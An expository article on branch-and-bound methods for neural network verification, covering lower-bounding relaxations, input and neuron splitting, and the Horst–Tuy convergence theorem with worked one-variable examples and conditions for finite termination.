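# Branch-and-bound for neural network verification: the conditions that guarantee convergence

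## How branch-and-bound certifies a neural network

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some set. A common requirement is local robustness, which means that when each pixel of a correctly classified image changes by at most a small amount ε, the network still assigns the image the same class. Testing can find an image that violates this requirement, but it can't prove robustness because there are far too many images to try. Branch-and-bound computes a guaranteed bound on the network's output over the whole set. If the bound is too loose to show whether the requirement holds, it splits the set into pieces and bounds each one separately.

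*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools in the field's annual contest still combine fast bounds with branch-and-bound. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, finding proofs for 1,982 and counterexamples for the other 1,182.

### Robustness as a minimum

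Suppose a network f takes an input z whose coordinates all lie between 0 and 1, and returns one score per class. The class with the highest score is the network's answer. Let z₀ be the given input and t its correct class. If distance means the largest change in any single coordinate, the inputs within ε of z₀ form a box: coordinate i runs from max(0, z₀ᵢ − ε) to min(1, z₀ᵢ + ε). For a rival class γ, the margin is

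g(z) = f_t(z) − f_γ(z).

The network scores t higher than γ at z exactly when g(z) > 0. It is therefore robust against the rival γ over the box exactly when the minimum of g there is positive. *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* (Abad Rocamora, Sahin et al., 2022) states the problem in this form and solves one such minimisation for each rival class.

The same method applies to many properties besides robustness. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, reduce any combination of linear inequalities on the outputs to a single number. A requirement cᵀy > b on the output vector y becomes an extra linear layer that computes cᵀy − b. Taking the minimum of several such quantities expresses "and", and taking the maximum expresses "or". In a ten-class problem, a single g can therefore cover all nine rival classes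 by taking the smallest of the nine margins. If the minimum of g over the inputs is positive, it is the amount by which the property holds, and if it is negative, the input that attains it is a counterexample.

A verifier is *sound* if it never certifies a false property. It is *complete* if it also settles every property, true or false, when given enough time. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, by Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), calls a method complete if it never returns "unknown" and reports a violation only where there is one, and treats termination after finitely many steps as a separate property. The developers of PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, include termination in completeness, since a search that never ends cannot settle a property. Their entry in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*,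 by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), calls the tool complete for ReLU networks, whose neurons output max(x, 0), because "it will always give a true or false result given enough time".

Users need soundness more than completeness. The 2026 competition awarded 10 points for a correct answer and none for "unknown", and deducted 150 for a wrong answer. Completeness takes a lot of computation. The robustness question is NP-complete even for ReLU networks, so no known method answers it quickly in every case.

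### The algorithm

The search maintains a list of open regions, meaning pieces of the input set that it has not yet dealt with. At the start the list has one entry, the whole box. For a region S, write L(S) for a lower bound, a number no greater than the minimum of g on S. Write U(S) for the value of g at some point of S, which can never be less than that minimum. Then:

1. Compute L(S). If L(S) > 0, then g is positive everywhere on S, so discard S. If no open region remains, stop: the property holds.
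2. Otherwise evaluate g at one or more points of S. If some point has g ≤ 0, stop: that point is a counterexample.
3. Otherwise split S into smaller regions that together cover it, and add them to the list.
4. Choose an open region and go back to step 1.

The optimisation literature says that a region discarded in step 1 has been *fathomed* or *pruned*.

Step 2 can use any method of picking points, because a single input that violates the property refutes it, however that input was found. Abad Rocamora and colleagues use projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves in the direction that lowers g and returns to the box whenever a move leaves it. The descent can get stuck in a local minimum, so failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that the property holds.

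With small changes, the loop computes the minimum of g itself. At step k, the search records a global upper bound U_k, the smallest value of g found so far, and a global lower bound L_k, the smallest lower bound among the open regions. It discards any region whose lower bound exceeds U_k, since the minimum cannot lie there, and stops once U_k − L_k falls below a chosen tolerance. Bunel and colleagues recover the yes-or-no version by starting U at zero. The search then immediately discards every region with a positive lower bound and stops if it finds a point where g is negative.

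These steps don't specify how to compute L(S), where to cut a region, or which region to take next. The method is sound as long as every lower bound is valid and the pieces of each region cover it. How fast the search runs and whether it ends depend on all three choices.

### Lower bounds

The lower bound that takes the least computation comes from *interval bound propagation*, which computes an interval containing each quantity in the network, one operation at a time. If a lies in [a₁, a₂] and b lies in [b₁, b₂], then a + b lies in [a₁ + b₁, a₂ + b₂] and a − b lies in [a₁ − b₂, a₂ − b₁]. The product ab lies between the smallest and the largest of the four products of endpoints. For an increasing activation function σ, such as ReLU, σ(a) lies in [σ(a₁), σ(a₂)]. One pass from input to output yields an interval for g, whose lower end is L(S).

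This bound is always valid but often loose. The rules combine the worst case of each quantity as if they were all independent, even when they depend on the same inputs. This is called the *dependency problem*. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018), which introduced the verifier ReluVal, illustrates it with a very small network. Interval arithmetic gives a maximum output of 22, which would require one hidden neuron to output 27 while its neighbour outputs 5, but no input produces both. Writing each neuron as a formula in the inputs x and y shows that the output simplifies to x + 2y, so its true range is [6, 16].

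The tightness of the bound also depends on the network. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) acknowledge that interval bounds can be quite weak for general networks, but show that a suitable training procedure produces networks on which these bounds are tight. This doesn't help when the task is to verify an existing network.

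A tighter bound comes from a *relaxation*: a simpler function or set of constraints that encloses the true one. Minimising over the larger, simpler set gives a value no greater than the true minimum, so the bound stays valid. Take a ReLU with input x̂ and output x, and suppose x̂ ranges over [l, u] with l < 0 < u. The tightest convex enclosure of its graph is a triangle:

x ≥ 0, x ≥ x̂, x ≤ u(x̂ − l)/(u − l).

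All three constraints are linear, so a linear programming solver can minimise over them.

The running example of Bunel and colleagues shows the difference. Two inputs x₁ and x₂ range over [−2, 2]. Write s for x₁ + x₂. The hidden neurons are a = max(s, 0) and b = max(−s, 0), the output is y = −a − b, and the property is y > −5, so we must prove that g = 5 − a − b is positive. Interval arithmetic bounds each hidden neuron by 4 and gives g ≥ 5 − 4 − 4 = −3, which neither proves nor disproves the property. The triangles give a ≤ (s + 4)/2 and b ≤ (4 − s)/2. Adding these yields a + b ≤ 4, so g ≥ 1, which proves the property without splitting. This bound is also the exact minimum of g.

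On larger networks a relaxation seldom gets this far, and a tight one takes longer to compute. Lu and Kumar (2019), in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, compare three relaxations of the ReLU. The two looser ones have closed-form solutions, while the triangle relaxation needs an iterative procedure. Verifiers therefore often accept a loose bound and tighten it by splitting the problem. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes branch-and-bound as splitting the problem when the relaxation raises a false alarm, so that the next bounds are more precise.

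The 2026 competition gives a rough idea of how much can be proved without splitting. One entrant, SuperSimple, searched for counterexamples by gradient descent and then tried to prove the property with bound propagation alone. It proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN, which does split, proved 1,982. Splitting does not explain the whole difference, because α,β-CROWN also had tighter bounds and, unlike SuperSimple, a GPU.

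### Splitting inputs or neurons

A search can split the input box. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cut the box at the midpoint of its widest side. The smaller boxes give narrower intervals at every layer and usually a better bound on the network's output.

The alternative is a *neuron split*, which divides a region by the value of one neuron's input. For a ReLU, one part contains the cases where that value is at least zero and the neuron passes it through unchanged. The other contains the cases where it is at most zero and the neuron outputs zero. Neither part needs a relaxation for that neuron. A region is then the set of network inputs that satisfy a list of neuron constraints, rather than a box.

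On the small network above, either kind of split makes the lower bound from interval arithmetic positive. Halving the range of x₁ raises the bound from −3 to −1 on each half. Halving the range of x₂ as well raises it to 1 on all four quarters, so three splits suffice. A single neuron split on the sign of s also gives g ≥ 1, because on either side one hidden neuron is zero and the other is at most 4. The neuron split works only if the bounding step uses the new constraint, and *Closing the Loop* (2026) points out that plain bound propagation may not.

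The number of inputs often determines whether a verifier splits inputs or neurons. ACAS Xu, a benchmark of networks for aircraft collision avoidance, has five inputs, so halving every side of the input box once makes 32 boxes. The competition's TinyImageNet benchmark has 9,408 inputs, so the same step would make 2⁹⁴⁰⁸ boxes. PyRAT therefore splits inputs on small networks and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

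### A complete run on one variable

A function of one variable is enough to illustrate a complete branch-and-bound search. Suppose we want to verify that g(z) = z − z² + 0.05 is positive on the interval [0, 1]. Its graph is an arch that is lowest at the two ends, where g = 0.05, so the property is true and has no counterexample.

On an interval [l, u] inside [0, 1], the term z is at least l and z² is at most u². Interval arithmetic gives

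L = l − u² + 0.05.

For the whole interval, the lower bound is 0 − 1 + 0.05 = −0.95, which is 1 below the true minimum because it combines z = 0 in the first term with z = 1 in the second. The search then splits each undecided interval at its midpoint until none remain.

| Depth | Interval | Lower bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0, 1] | −0.9500 | split |
| 1 | [0, 1/2] | −0.2000 | split |
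| 1 | [1/2, 1] | −0.4500 | split |
| 2 | [0, 1/4] | −0.0125 | split |
| 2 | [1/4, 1/2] | 0.0500 | certified |
| 2 | [1/2, 3/4] | −0.0125 | split |
| 2 | [3/4, 1] | −0.2000 | split |
| 3 | [0, 1/8] | 0.0344 | certified |
| 3 | [1/8, 1/4] | 0.1125 | certified |
| 3 | [1/2, 5/8] | 0.1594 | certified |
| 3 | [5/8, 3/4] | 0.1125 | certified |
| 3 | [3/4, 7/8] | 0.0344 | certified |
| 3 | [7/8, 1] | −0.0750 | split |
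| 4 | [7/8, 15/16] | 0.0461 | certified |
| 4 | [15/16, 1] | −0.0125 | split |
| 5 | [15/16, 31/32] | 0.0490 | certified |
| 5 | [31/32, 1] | 0.0188 | certified |

The tree closes after 8 splits with 9 certified intervals, which together cover [0, 1]. The widest interval has width 1/4, and the two narrowest, next to z = 1, have width 1/32.

The bound can be rewritten as L = g(u) − (u − l), which shows why the search has to cut so finely there. An interval passes exactly when its width is less than g at its right end. For an interval ending at z = 1, g(u) is only 0.05, so a width of 1/16 = 0.0625 is too large and 1/32 is the first halving that fits. For one ending at z = 1/2, g(u) is 0.3, so a width of 1/4 is small enough. The left end of the arch is just as low as the right, yet an interval of width 1/8 passes there. Pairing the wrong endpoints loosens the bound only slightly near zero, where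 z² hardly changes, but much more near one, where z² is steep.

On [l, u], the bound falls short of the true minimum by exactly (u − l) times the smaller of 1 and l + u. This shortfall goes to zero as the intervals narrow, which is why the search finishes. How soon it finishes depends on the margin by which the property holds. With 0.005 in place of 0.05, the last interval would have to shrink to a width of 1/256. With −0.05, evaluating g at z = 0 would give a counterexample and end the search at the first step.

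The bound is loose because of how g is written. If the same function is written as z(1 − z) + 0.05, both factors lie in [0, 1], so interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 0.05 on the whole interval and certifies the property without a split. Nobody can find such a rewriting by hand for a network with thousands of neurons, so branch-and-bound has to tighten the bounds by splitting.

### From integer programming to networks

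Branch-and-bound was developed decades before it was used on neural networks. Cook (2012) traces its components to a 1957 paper by Harry Markowitz and Alan Manne, who described them explicitly but said that they had no automatic algorithm. Ailsa Land and Alison Doig supplied one in *An Automatic Method of Solving Discrete Programming Problems* (1960), for linear programmes in which some or all of the variables must take discrete values. Splitting on discrete variables must end if each has finitely many possible values, but splitting on a continuous variable can continue forever, because any interval can be halved again.

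Mitten's *Branch-and-Bound Methods* (1970) described the procedure in general terms and gave conditions for convergence when the search never finishes. In *A general class of branch-and-bound methods in global optimization* (1986), Reiner Horst established a necessary and sufficient condition for convergence in global optimisation, the search for the lowest value of a function that may have many local minima. Horst and Hoang Tuy then covered the method at length in *Branch and Bound* (1990), a chapter of their textbook *Global Optimization*.

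Several early network verifiers developed from work on SMT solvers, programs that decide whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) showed that two of these verifiers, Reluplex and Planet, were forms of branch-and-bound. The 2020 paper extended the account to ReluVal and its successor Neurify.

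| Verifier | What it splits | How it bounds | Which region comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | neurons whose constraints it has had to repair too often | a loose relaxation of each ReLU | left to the SMT solver |
| Planet | neurons, in no particular order of priority | the triangle relaxation | simple enumeration |
| ReluVal | inputs, ranked by gradient | intervals carried as formulas | simple enumeration |
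| Neurify | neurons, ranked by gradient | a linear programming solver | simple enumeration |

After comparing the tools side by side, Bunel and his co-authors recombined their parts into verifiers that were in some cases almost a hundred times faster than the previous best. The last column received less attention. According to the 2020 paper, none of the four verifiers appeared to give priority to any region.

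The choice of the next region may not matter much for proving a property quickly, but it might matter for a guarantee, because the convergence theory of Horst and Tuy places conditions on that choice as well as on the bounds. In the one-variable example, the bounds tightened with every cut and the list of open intervals soon ran out. With a real network, neither is obvious. The bounds might stay loose however small the regions become, or the search might keep cutting one corner of the box and never return to the rest. Either problem could keep the search from reaching the right answer.

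## The convergence theorem of Horst and Tuy

The theorem of Horst and Tuy guarantees that the global lower and upper bounds converge to the minimum under two conditions. The bounds must be *consistent*, so that they do not stay loose, and the choice of the next region must be *bound improving*, so that no region is neglected.

The theorem concerns the version of branch-and-bound that computes the minimum of g, here with zero tolerance. The margin g is continuous and the input set is a closed box D, so g attains a minimum g* on D. Each split produces finitely many pieces, and the search evaluates g at some point of each. The search stops if L_k = U_k, because both then equal g*. Otherwise it runs forever, and the theorem describes the limits of L_k and U_k.

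### The two conditions

An endless chain is a sequence of regions S₀ ⊇ S₁ ⊇ S₂ ⊇ … in which the search splits every S_q and S_{q+1} is one of the resulting pieces. Write u_q for the global upper bound at the step when the search splits S_q. The bounding is *consistent* if the search can split every open region further, and if every endless chain satisfies

lim (u_q − L(S_q)) = 0 as q → ∞.

The gap between the lower bounds along the chain and U_k, the best value of g found so far, must shrink to zero. This condition applies only to chains that the search produces. If a region's lower bound exceeds U_k, the search discards the region and the chain ends.

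The requirement that every open region can be split prevents the search from getting stuck on a region with an inconclusive bound and no remaining split, but the search doesn't have to split every region. *Consistent refinement*, a related notion in *Global Optimization Algorithm for Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Programs with Trigonometric Functions* (2025), similarly requires every partition to be eligible for refinement at every iteration. Some partitions may never be refined, for instance when the optimal solution falls on one of the initial partition points.

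The selection is *bound improving* if for every step k there is a step j ≥ k at which the search splits a region S with

L(S) = L_j = min { L(T) : T open at step j }.

So the search must repeatedly select a region with the smallest lower bound. Best-first search does this at every step. Another rule may first spend a million steps in one corner of the box, because the definition allows any finite delay before the search returns to such a region.

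Let z_k be the point at which the search found the value U_k. The theorem, number IV.3 in the 1996 edition of the book, then reads as follows. If the bounding is consistent and the selection is bound improving,

lim L_k = lim g(z_k) = g* = lim U_k as k → ∞.

### Which upper bound enters the definition

The number u_q is the smallest value of g found anywhere in D. Restatements of the definition differ on whether the upper bound comes from the whole search or from a single branch. Abad Rocamora and colleagues introduce it as that of the branch starting at the chosen region. *Global optimization of bounded factorable functions with discontinuities* (Wechsung and Barton, 2014) extends the theory to functions with jumps, and its proof of consistency compares each region's lower bound with the best value of the whole search. *Introduction to Global Optimization* (Liberti, 2008) gives a condition,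 following a 1998 work by Tuy, that likewise requires the lower bounds to approach the limit of the overall best value.

The two readings give different results for g(z) = z on [0, 1] with the crude lower bound L(S) = −w for every interval S of width w. This bound is valid because g is never negative. Once the search has evaluated g at 0, the global upper bound is 0, so the gap u_q − L(S_q) equals the width of S_q, which goes to zero under repeated halving. The bounds are therefore consistent, and under best-first search L_k rises to the true minimum, 0. But g is at least 1/2 everywhere on [1/2, 1]. If the gap used only values from that branch, it would never fall below 1/2, and the definition would exclude a search that converges.

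The branch version is a stronger requirement, and it is easier to check because it doesn't depend on what happens elsewhere in the search. Let U(S_q) be the value of g that the search found in S_q. Then

L(S_q) ≤ u_q ≤ U(S_q).

The left inequality holds because the search has not discarded S_q, and the right one holds because u_q is the best value found anywhere. If U(S_q) − L(S_q) goes to zero, then u_q − L(S_q) does too. Abad Rocamora and colleagues rely on this comparison in their convergence proof, so their wording does not invalidate the result.

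### The proof

The argument needs one more property, *monotone* bounds: if T is a piece of S, then L(T) ≥ L(S).

With monotone bounds, L_k never falls. When the search splits a region S, each piece has a lower bound of at least L(S), which is at least L_k. Discarding regions can't lower the smallest of the remaining bounds either. U_k never rises, because it is the smallest value found so far.

The true minimum g* always lies between L_k and U_k. Since U_k is a value of g, it is at least g*. To show that L_k ≤ g*, let z* be a point with g(z*) = g*. The pieces of a split cover the region they replace, so after every split some piece contains z*. The search never discards a region containing z*, because the region's lower bound is at most g* and g* ≤ U_k. Some open region therefore contains z* at every step, so L_k ≤ g*.

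A sequence that never falls and has a ceiling converges, as does one that never rises and has a floor. So L_k has a limit L_∞, U_k has a limit U_∞, and

L_∞ ≤ g* ≤ U_∞.

If the search stops, both bounds already equal g*. If it doesn't stop, we still have to show that U_∞ ≤ L_∞.

Call a split *bound-attaining* if the region being split has the smallest lower bound at that step. Bound-improving selection makes infinitely many such splits, all of them inside D. The search splits D itself only once, into finitely many pieces, so at least one piece contains infinitely many of the later bound-attaining splits. Let S₁ be such a piece. The search must eventually split S₁, since no other split can happen inside it before then. One of the pieces of S₁ again contains infinitely many bound-attaining splits, and it becomes S₂. Continuing in this way gives an endless chain

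D = S₀ ⊇ S₁ ⊇ S₂ ⊇ …

in which every region contains infinitely many bound-attaining splits. This is an application of König's lemma, which states that an infinite tree whose nodes each have finitely many children contains an infinite path.

Consistency now applies to the chain, so u_q − L(S_q) → 0. The search splits S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on at later and later steps, which means that u_q → U_∞. Therefore

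L(S_q) → U_∞.

Now fix one region S_q of the chain. At some later step j the search makes a bound-attaining split of a region T inside S_q. Because T has the smallest lower bound at that step, L(T) = L_j, and L_j ≤ L_∞. Because T descends from S_q, monotonicity gives L(S_q) ≤ L(T). Together,

L(S_q) ≤ L(T) = L_j ≤ L_∞.

This holds for every q, and the left side tends to U_∞, so U_∞ ≤ L_∞. The limits L_∞ and U_∞ both equal g*, and since g(z_k) = U_k, the values at the best points have the same limit. ∎

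Bound-improving selection ensures that the global lower bound L_k converges to U_∞ along with the chain's lower bounds. Without it, an endless chain would still exist and its lower bounds would still approach U_∞, but L_k could stay far below U_∞ because of a region that the search never selects.

### Why the bounds must be monotone

Consistency limits the bounds only along endless chains. Suppose every split leaves one piece outside the chain with a very poor bound, and splitting that piece gives good bounds. No endless chain passes through the poor pieces, so the bounds are consistent. But L_k drops each time such a piece appears and never converges. Requiring the bounds to be monotone rules out these drops.

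Interval arithmetic is monotone because narrower input intervals give narrower output intervals at every operation. McCormick relaxations build a convex function below g by following the formula for g one operation at a time. Wechsung and Barton prove that these relaxations are also monotone, meaning that shrinking the region never lowers the convex function.

A routine that chooses between relaxations may not be monotone. For example, the function g(z) = max(z, 0) − z is 0 for z ≥ 0 and positive for z < 0. Both z and 0 are valid linear lower bounds for max(z, 0). Suppose a verifier uses z on an interval [l, u] when u ≥ −l, and uses 0 otherwise. On [−1, 1.2] it uses z and gets g ≥ z − z = 0, which is exact. Splitting at the midpoint gives the left half [−1, 0.1], where the verifier uses 0 and gets only g ≥ −z ≥ −0.1, so the bound is worse on the smaller interval.

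In *Generalized subinterval selection criteria for interval global optimization*, Csendes gives a simple repair for interval methods: intersect each new interval with the one computed for the parent region. For lower bounds, this means replacing L(T) with the larger of L(T) and L(S) whenever T is a piece of S. The new bound is still valid because the minimum over a piece can't be lower than the minimum over the whole region. It also preserves consistency, since raising a lower bound that remains valid can only narrow the gap. In the example, the left half would keep its parent's bound of 0.

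### How to show that bounds are consistent

Checking the definition directly would require knowing every chain the search might produce. Most proofs instead combine a property of the splitting with a property of the bounds.

A subdivision is *exhaustive* if every infinite sequence of nested regions shrinks to a single point. For boxes, this means the width of every side goes to zero. The bounds must also become exact in the limit, so that L(S_q) → g(z̄) whenever the boxes S_q shrink to a point z̄. Csendes uses a slightly stronger condition, the *zero convergence property*, which requires the width of the whole interval computed for g to go to zero whenever the width of the box does.

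Together these two properties imply consistency. Let S_q shrink to z̄, and let U(S_q) be the value of g at the point the search evaluated in S_q. That point also tends to z̄, so U(S_q) → g(z̄) by continuity. Since L(S_q) has the same limit, U(S_q) − L(S_q) → 0. The gap u_q − L(S_q) lies between 0 and U(S_q) − L(S_q), so it also tends to 0. Evaluating the midpoint of each box is enough for convergence, though a good local search finds low values sooner.

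Interval bound propagation becomes exact in this sense on any network built from finitely many additions, multiplications and continuous activation functions. As the input intervals shrink to points, the output interval of each operation in turn also shrinks to a point, up to g.

Under these two properties, any point z̄ to which an endless chain shrinks must be a minimiser. Consistency gives L(S_q) → U_∞ along the chain, and the theorem shows that U_∞ = g*. Exactness gives L(S_q) → g(z̄), so g(z̄) = g*. In the earlier one-variable example, g(z) = z − z² + 0.05 on [0, 1], the minimum 0.05 occurs at z = 0 and z = 1. A search for the minimum splits the intervals at those two ends forever and eventually discards every interval that stays a fixed distance away from both.

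Cutting a box at the midpoint of its widest side is exhaustive, which we can prove by counting cuts. Suppose the box has d sides and the widest has width w. While any side is longer than w/2, the next cut halves one of those long sides, leaving it at most w/2. There are at most d long sides to begin with, so after d cuts along any chain every side has width at most w/2. After another d cuts every side has width at most w/4, and so on towards zero. Abad Rocamora and colleagues argue instead that the widest side becomes strictly shorter with every cut and therefore tends to zero. Their argument is incomplete because cutting one of two sides tied for widest leaves the maximum width unchanged, and because a strictly decreasing sequence of positive numbers need not tend to zero.

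### A coordinate that the search never cuts

If the subdivision isn't exhaustive, a search can fail even with exact bounds in the limit and the best possible selection rule. Consider

g(x, y) = y − y² + 0.05

on the unit square, with interval arithmetic for the bounds, and suppose that the search cuts only the x side. After any number of cuts, every region is a strip [a, b] × [0, 1] in which y still ranges over the whole of [0, 1]. The lower bound on each strip is therefore

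L = 0 − 1 + 0.05 = −0.95.

The true minimum is 0.05, so the property g > 0 holds, but the search can never prove it. The search can always split every strip again, its bounds are monotone, and it may use best-first selection, but it does not satisfy the limit in the definition of consistency. No value of g is below 0.05, so u_q − L(S_q) stays at 1 or more along every chain. The strips shrink to a line segment, where the interval bound remains loose. Cutting y instead of x would reduce the problem to the one-variable search that finished after 8 splits.

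No sensible rule would choose x here, because x has no effect on g. But many searches choose the coordinate to cut by a score that estimates its effect, and such a score can lead to a less obvious mistake. One common score is the *smear value*, the width of the box in a coordinate multiplied by the largest slope of the function in that direction. *Sensitivity-based Heuristic for Guaranteed Global Optimization with Nonlinear Ordinary Differential Equations* (Alexandre dit Sandretto, 2018) describes bisection by smear value as often the most efficient heuristic for this kind of search. ReluVal's gradient ranking is a score of the same type.

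The width factor gives some protection. If a coordinate goes uncut, its width stays the same while the others shrink, so its score eventually becomes the largest, provided that its slope doesn't vanish. But a coordinate can have zero slope and still loosen the bound. Take

g(x, y) = x + y − y + 0.05

on the unit square. The slope in y is 1 − 1 = 0, so the smear value of y is zero and the search always cuts x. Interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of y separately, so the strip next to x = 0 has the lower bound 0 + 0 − 1 + 0.05 = −0.95 at every depth. The true minimum is again 0.05. A network contains this kind of cancellation when two neurons compute the same quantity and a later layer subtracts one from the other. Bounds carried as formulas would cancel the two terms.

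The subdivision is exhaustive if the search cuts the widest side at its midpoint infinitely often along every infinite chain, regardless of the cuts in between. The search can therefore follow a score at most levels of the tree and, as a safeguard, cut the widest side at, say, every tenth level. Csendes's convergence theorem likewise assumes a *balanced* choice of direction, which prevents any coordinate from going unsplit indefinitely.

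Exhaustive subdivision is sufficient for consistency but not necessary. For g(x, y) = x − x² + y + 0.05, cutting x alone closes the gap, because interval arithmetic uses y = 0 in the lower bound on every strip, and g is smallest there for each x. The regions of a neuron-splitting search also need not shrink to points, and when they don't, consistency needs a different proof.

### Necessary conditions and strong consistency

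Like Horst's 1986 condition, consistency is necessary for convergence as well as sufficient, provided that its definition uses the global upper bound. At the step when the search splits S_q, the region is open, so

L_k ≤ L(S_q) ≤ U_k.

If L_k and U_k converge to the same number, the gap u_q − L(S_q) must go to zero along every endless chain. So if a search has monotone bounds and bound-improving selection and can always split further, it converges exactly when the limit condition holds. The converse fails for the branch version, as the example g(z) = z showed.

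Horst and Tuy also give a weaker condition on the choice of region, *complete* selection, which is unrelated to the completeness of a verifier. It allows a region to stay open forever as long as g takes no value below U_∞ in it. Wechsung and Barton note that with consistent bounds and complete selection, the best points found accumulate only at minimisers. Liberti proves a similar result by contradiction. Suppose some point x had g(x) < U_∞. The search could never discard the region containing x and, under the selection condition, it could not leave that region unsplit forever, so it would produce an endless chain of regions around x. Their lower bounds could not exceed g(x), but consistency would require them to approach U_∞, which is greater than g(x).

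This argument proves only that U_k → g*. In the one-variable example, a search could keep splitting inside [0, 1/2] forever and never split [1/2, 1]. It would find the correct minimum, 0.05, at z = 0, but L_k would stay at −0.45. A verifier uses the lower bound to prove a property, so it needs the stronger, bound-improving condition.

Horst introduced *strong consistency* in 1988 as a condition on the lower bounds only. For a continuous g and an exhaustive subdivision, it requires that whenever nested regions shrink to a point z̄, some subsequence of their lower bounds converges to g(z̄). If the bounds are monotone, the whole sequence then converges to g(z̄).

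The notion is useful when the search can't determine whether a region is *feasible*, that is, whether it contains a point that satisfies all the problem's constraints. In a box of network inputs, every point is allowed, so any evaluation of g gives a valid upper bound. If the inputs must also satisfy another constraint, such as a nonlinear equation, the search may take a long time to find an allowed point, and until then it has no upper bound to compare with L(S).

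Wechsung and Barton restate Horst's theorem for this setting. Exhaustive subdivision, bound-improving selection and strongly consistent bounds together give L_k → g*, provided that the test for discarding infeasible regions is *certain in the limit*, which means that the search can't converge to a point that violates the constraints. The proof follows the earlier one but doesn't use U_k. Bound-improving selection again gives a chain with L(S_q) ≤ L_∞ for every q. The lower bounds on this chain tend to g(z̄), and z̄ satisfies the constraints, so g(z̄) ≥ g*. Hence L_∞ ≥ g*. Since L_k never exceeds g*, L_∞ = g*.

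In *On consistency of bounding operations in deterministic global optimization*, Horst (1989) clarified a notion of convergence used in the 1988 work and gave a simpler proof that bounds from convex envelopes are consistent. The convex envelope of g on a region is the largest convex function that never exceeds g there.

For a continuous g on a box, strongly consistent bounds under an exhaustive subdivision are also consistent, because the values of g on a shrinking region approach the same limit as its lower bounds. This can fail for a discontinuous g, because if g drops to its minimum at one isolated point, the lower bounds may converge to that minimum while every point the search evaluates has a much higher value. Wechsung and Barton therefore add an assumption for discontinuous functions, under which points with nearly minimal values fill a set of positive volume next to some minimiser.

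### No rate and no step count

The two conditions do not determine how fast the gap closes. In the one-variable example, five halvings in a row were enough. Suppose instead that the bound fell short by 1/(n + 1) on an interval of width 1/2ⁿ. These bounds would also be consistent, and the theorem would still apply, but the shortfall would drop below the margin of 0.05 only after 20 halvings in a row, at a width of less than one millionth.

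Estimating the speed of convergence requires more information about g or the bounds. Mitten's *Branch-and-Bound Methods* gives an example with much more structure, Fibonacci search, which narrows down the minimum of a function with a single valley. The paper treats this search as an endless branch-and-bound procedure with an optimal convergence rule. A neural network's margin can have many valleys, so that rule doesn't carry over.

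The theorem doesn't guarantee that the search stops, either. Liberti notes that the general framework doesn't guarantee convergence in finitely many steps, so most implementations accept a solution within a tolerance ε of the optimum. With a tolerance of zero, the search in the one-variable example would never stop. An interval of width w that ends at z = 1 has the lower bound 0.05 − w, which is below the minimum of 0.05 for every positive w, so L_k approaches 0.05 without reaching it. The yes-or-no version stopped because it only had to raise the lower bounds above zero.

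## From convergence in the limit to an answer in finite time

Under the theorem's two conditions, L_k and U_k converge to the minimum g*. Verification requires only the sign of g*. Whether the bounds determine that sign in finitely many steps depends on whether g* is positive, negative or zero.

### Positive, negative and zero minima

Suppose g* > 0. Since L_k converges to a positive number, it exceeds zero after finitely many steps. Every open region then has a positive lower bound, and every region that the search discarded earlier had a lower bound above g*. So g is positive on the whole box, which proves the property. Under best-first search, the yes-or-no version makes the same splits up to that point, because it never splits a region with a positive bound while another region has a bound of zero or less.

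If g* < 0, then U_k falls below zero after finitely many steps. Since U_k is the value of g at a point the search has evaluated, that point is a counterexample.

If g* = 0, then L_k ≤ 0 ≤ U_k at every step. The property g > 0 is false because g equals zero somewhere, but convergence no longer guarantees an answer in finite time. A region that contains a minimiser can't have a valid lower bound above zero, so the search never discards it. The search ends only if it evaluates g at a point where g is exactly zero.

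The function g(z) = z − z² + c on [0, 1] shows all three outcomes. Its minimum is c, at z = 0 and z = 1. Suppose the search uses interval bounds and evaluates g only at midpoints. On a subinterval of width w ending at z = 1, the lower bound is c − w and the midpoint value is c + w/2 − w²/4.

| Width w | Lower bound, c = 0.01 | Lower bound, c = 0 | Midpoint value, c = 0 | Midpoint value, c = −0.01 |
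|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | −0.0525 | −0.0625 | 0.0303 | 0.0203 |
| 1/32 | −0.0213 | −0.0313 | 0.0154 | 0.0054 |
| 1/64 | −0.0056 | −0.0156 | 0.0078 | −0.0022 |
| 1/128 | 0.0022 | −0.0078 | 0.0039 | search has ended |

With c = 0.01, the last interval passes at width 1/128, and the proof takes 12 splits. With c = −0.01, best-first search finds the first counterexample at its ninth split, at z = 127/128, the midpoint of an interval of width 1/64. With c = 0, the search runs forever, because every midpoint lies strictly between 0 and 1, where z − z² is positive, and the lower bound beside z = 1 is −w, which is negative at every depth.

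Evaluating the endpoints would settle the case c = 0 immediately, since g(0) = 0, but only because the minimiser is an endpoint. The function (z² − 1/2)² has its only zero on [0, 1] at 1/√2, which is irrational. Repeated halving produces only fractions whose denominators are powers of two, so the search would never evaluate this function at its zero.

An exact tie between two classes may be rare, but branch-and-bound takes many steps to distinguish a near tie from an exact one. After any finite number of steps, the bounds show only that the minimum g* lies between L_k and U_k. If L_k is negative and U_k is positive, g* could be negative, zero or positive.

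### Stopping at a tolerance

The usual remedy is to choose a tolerance ε > 0 and stop once U_k − L_k ≤ ε. Because both bounds converge to the same number, the search stops after finitely many steps whatever the sign of g*. If L_k ≤ 0 < U_k when it stops, then g* lies between −ε and ε.

If the verifier then reports that the property holds, it is unsound, because g* may be negative. If it reports a violation, the point it gives as a counterexample may have a positive margin. If it reports "unknown", it is sound but incomplete.

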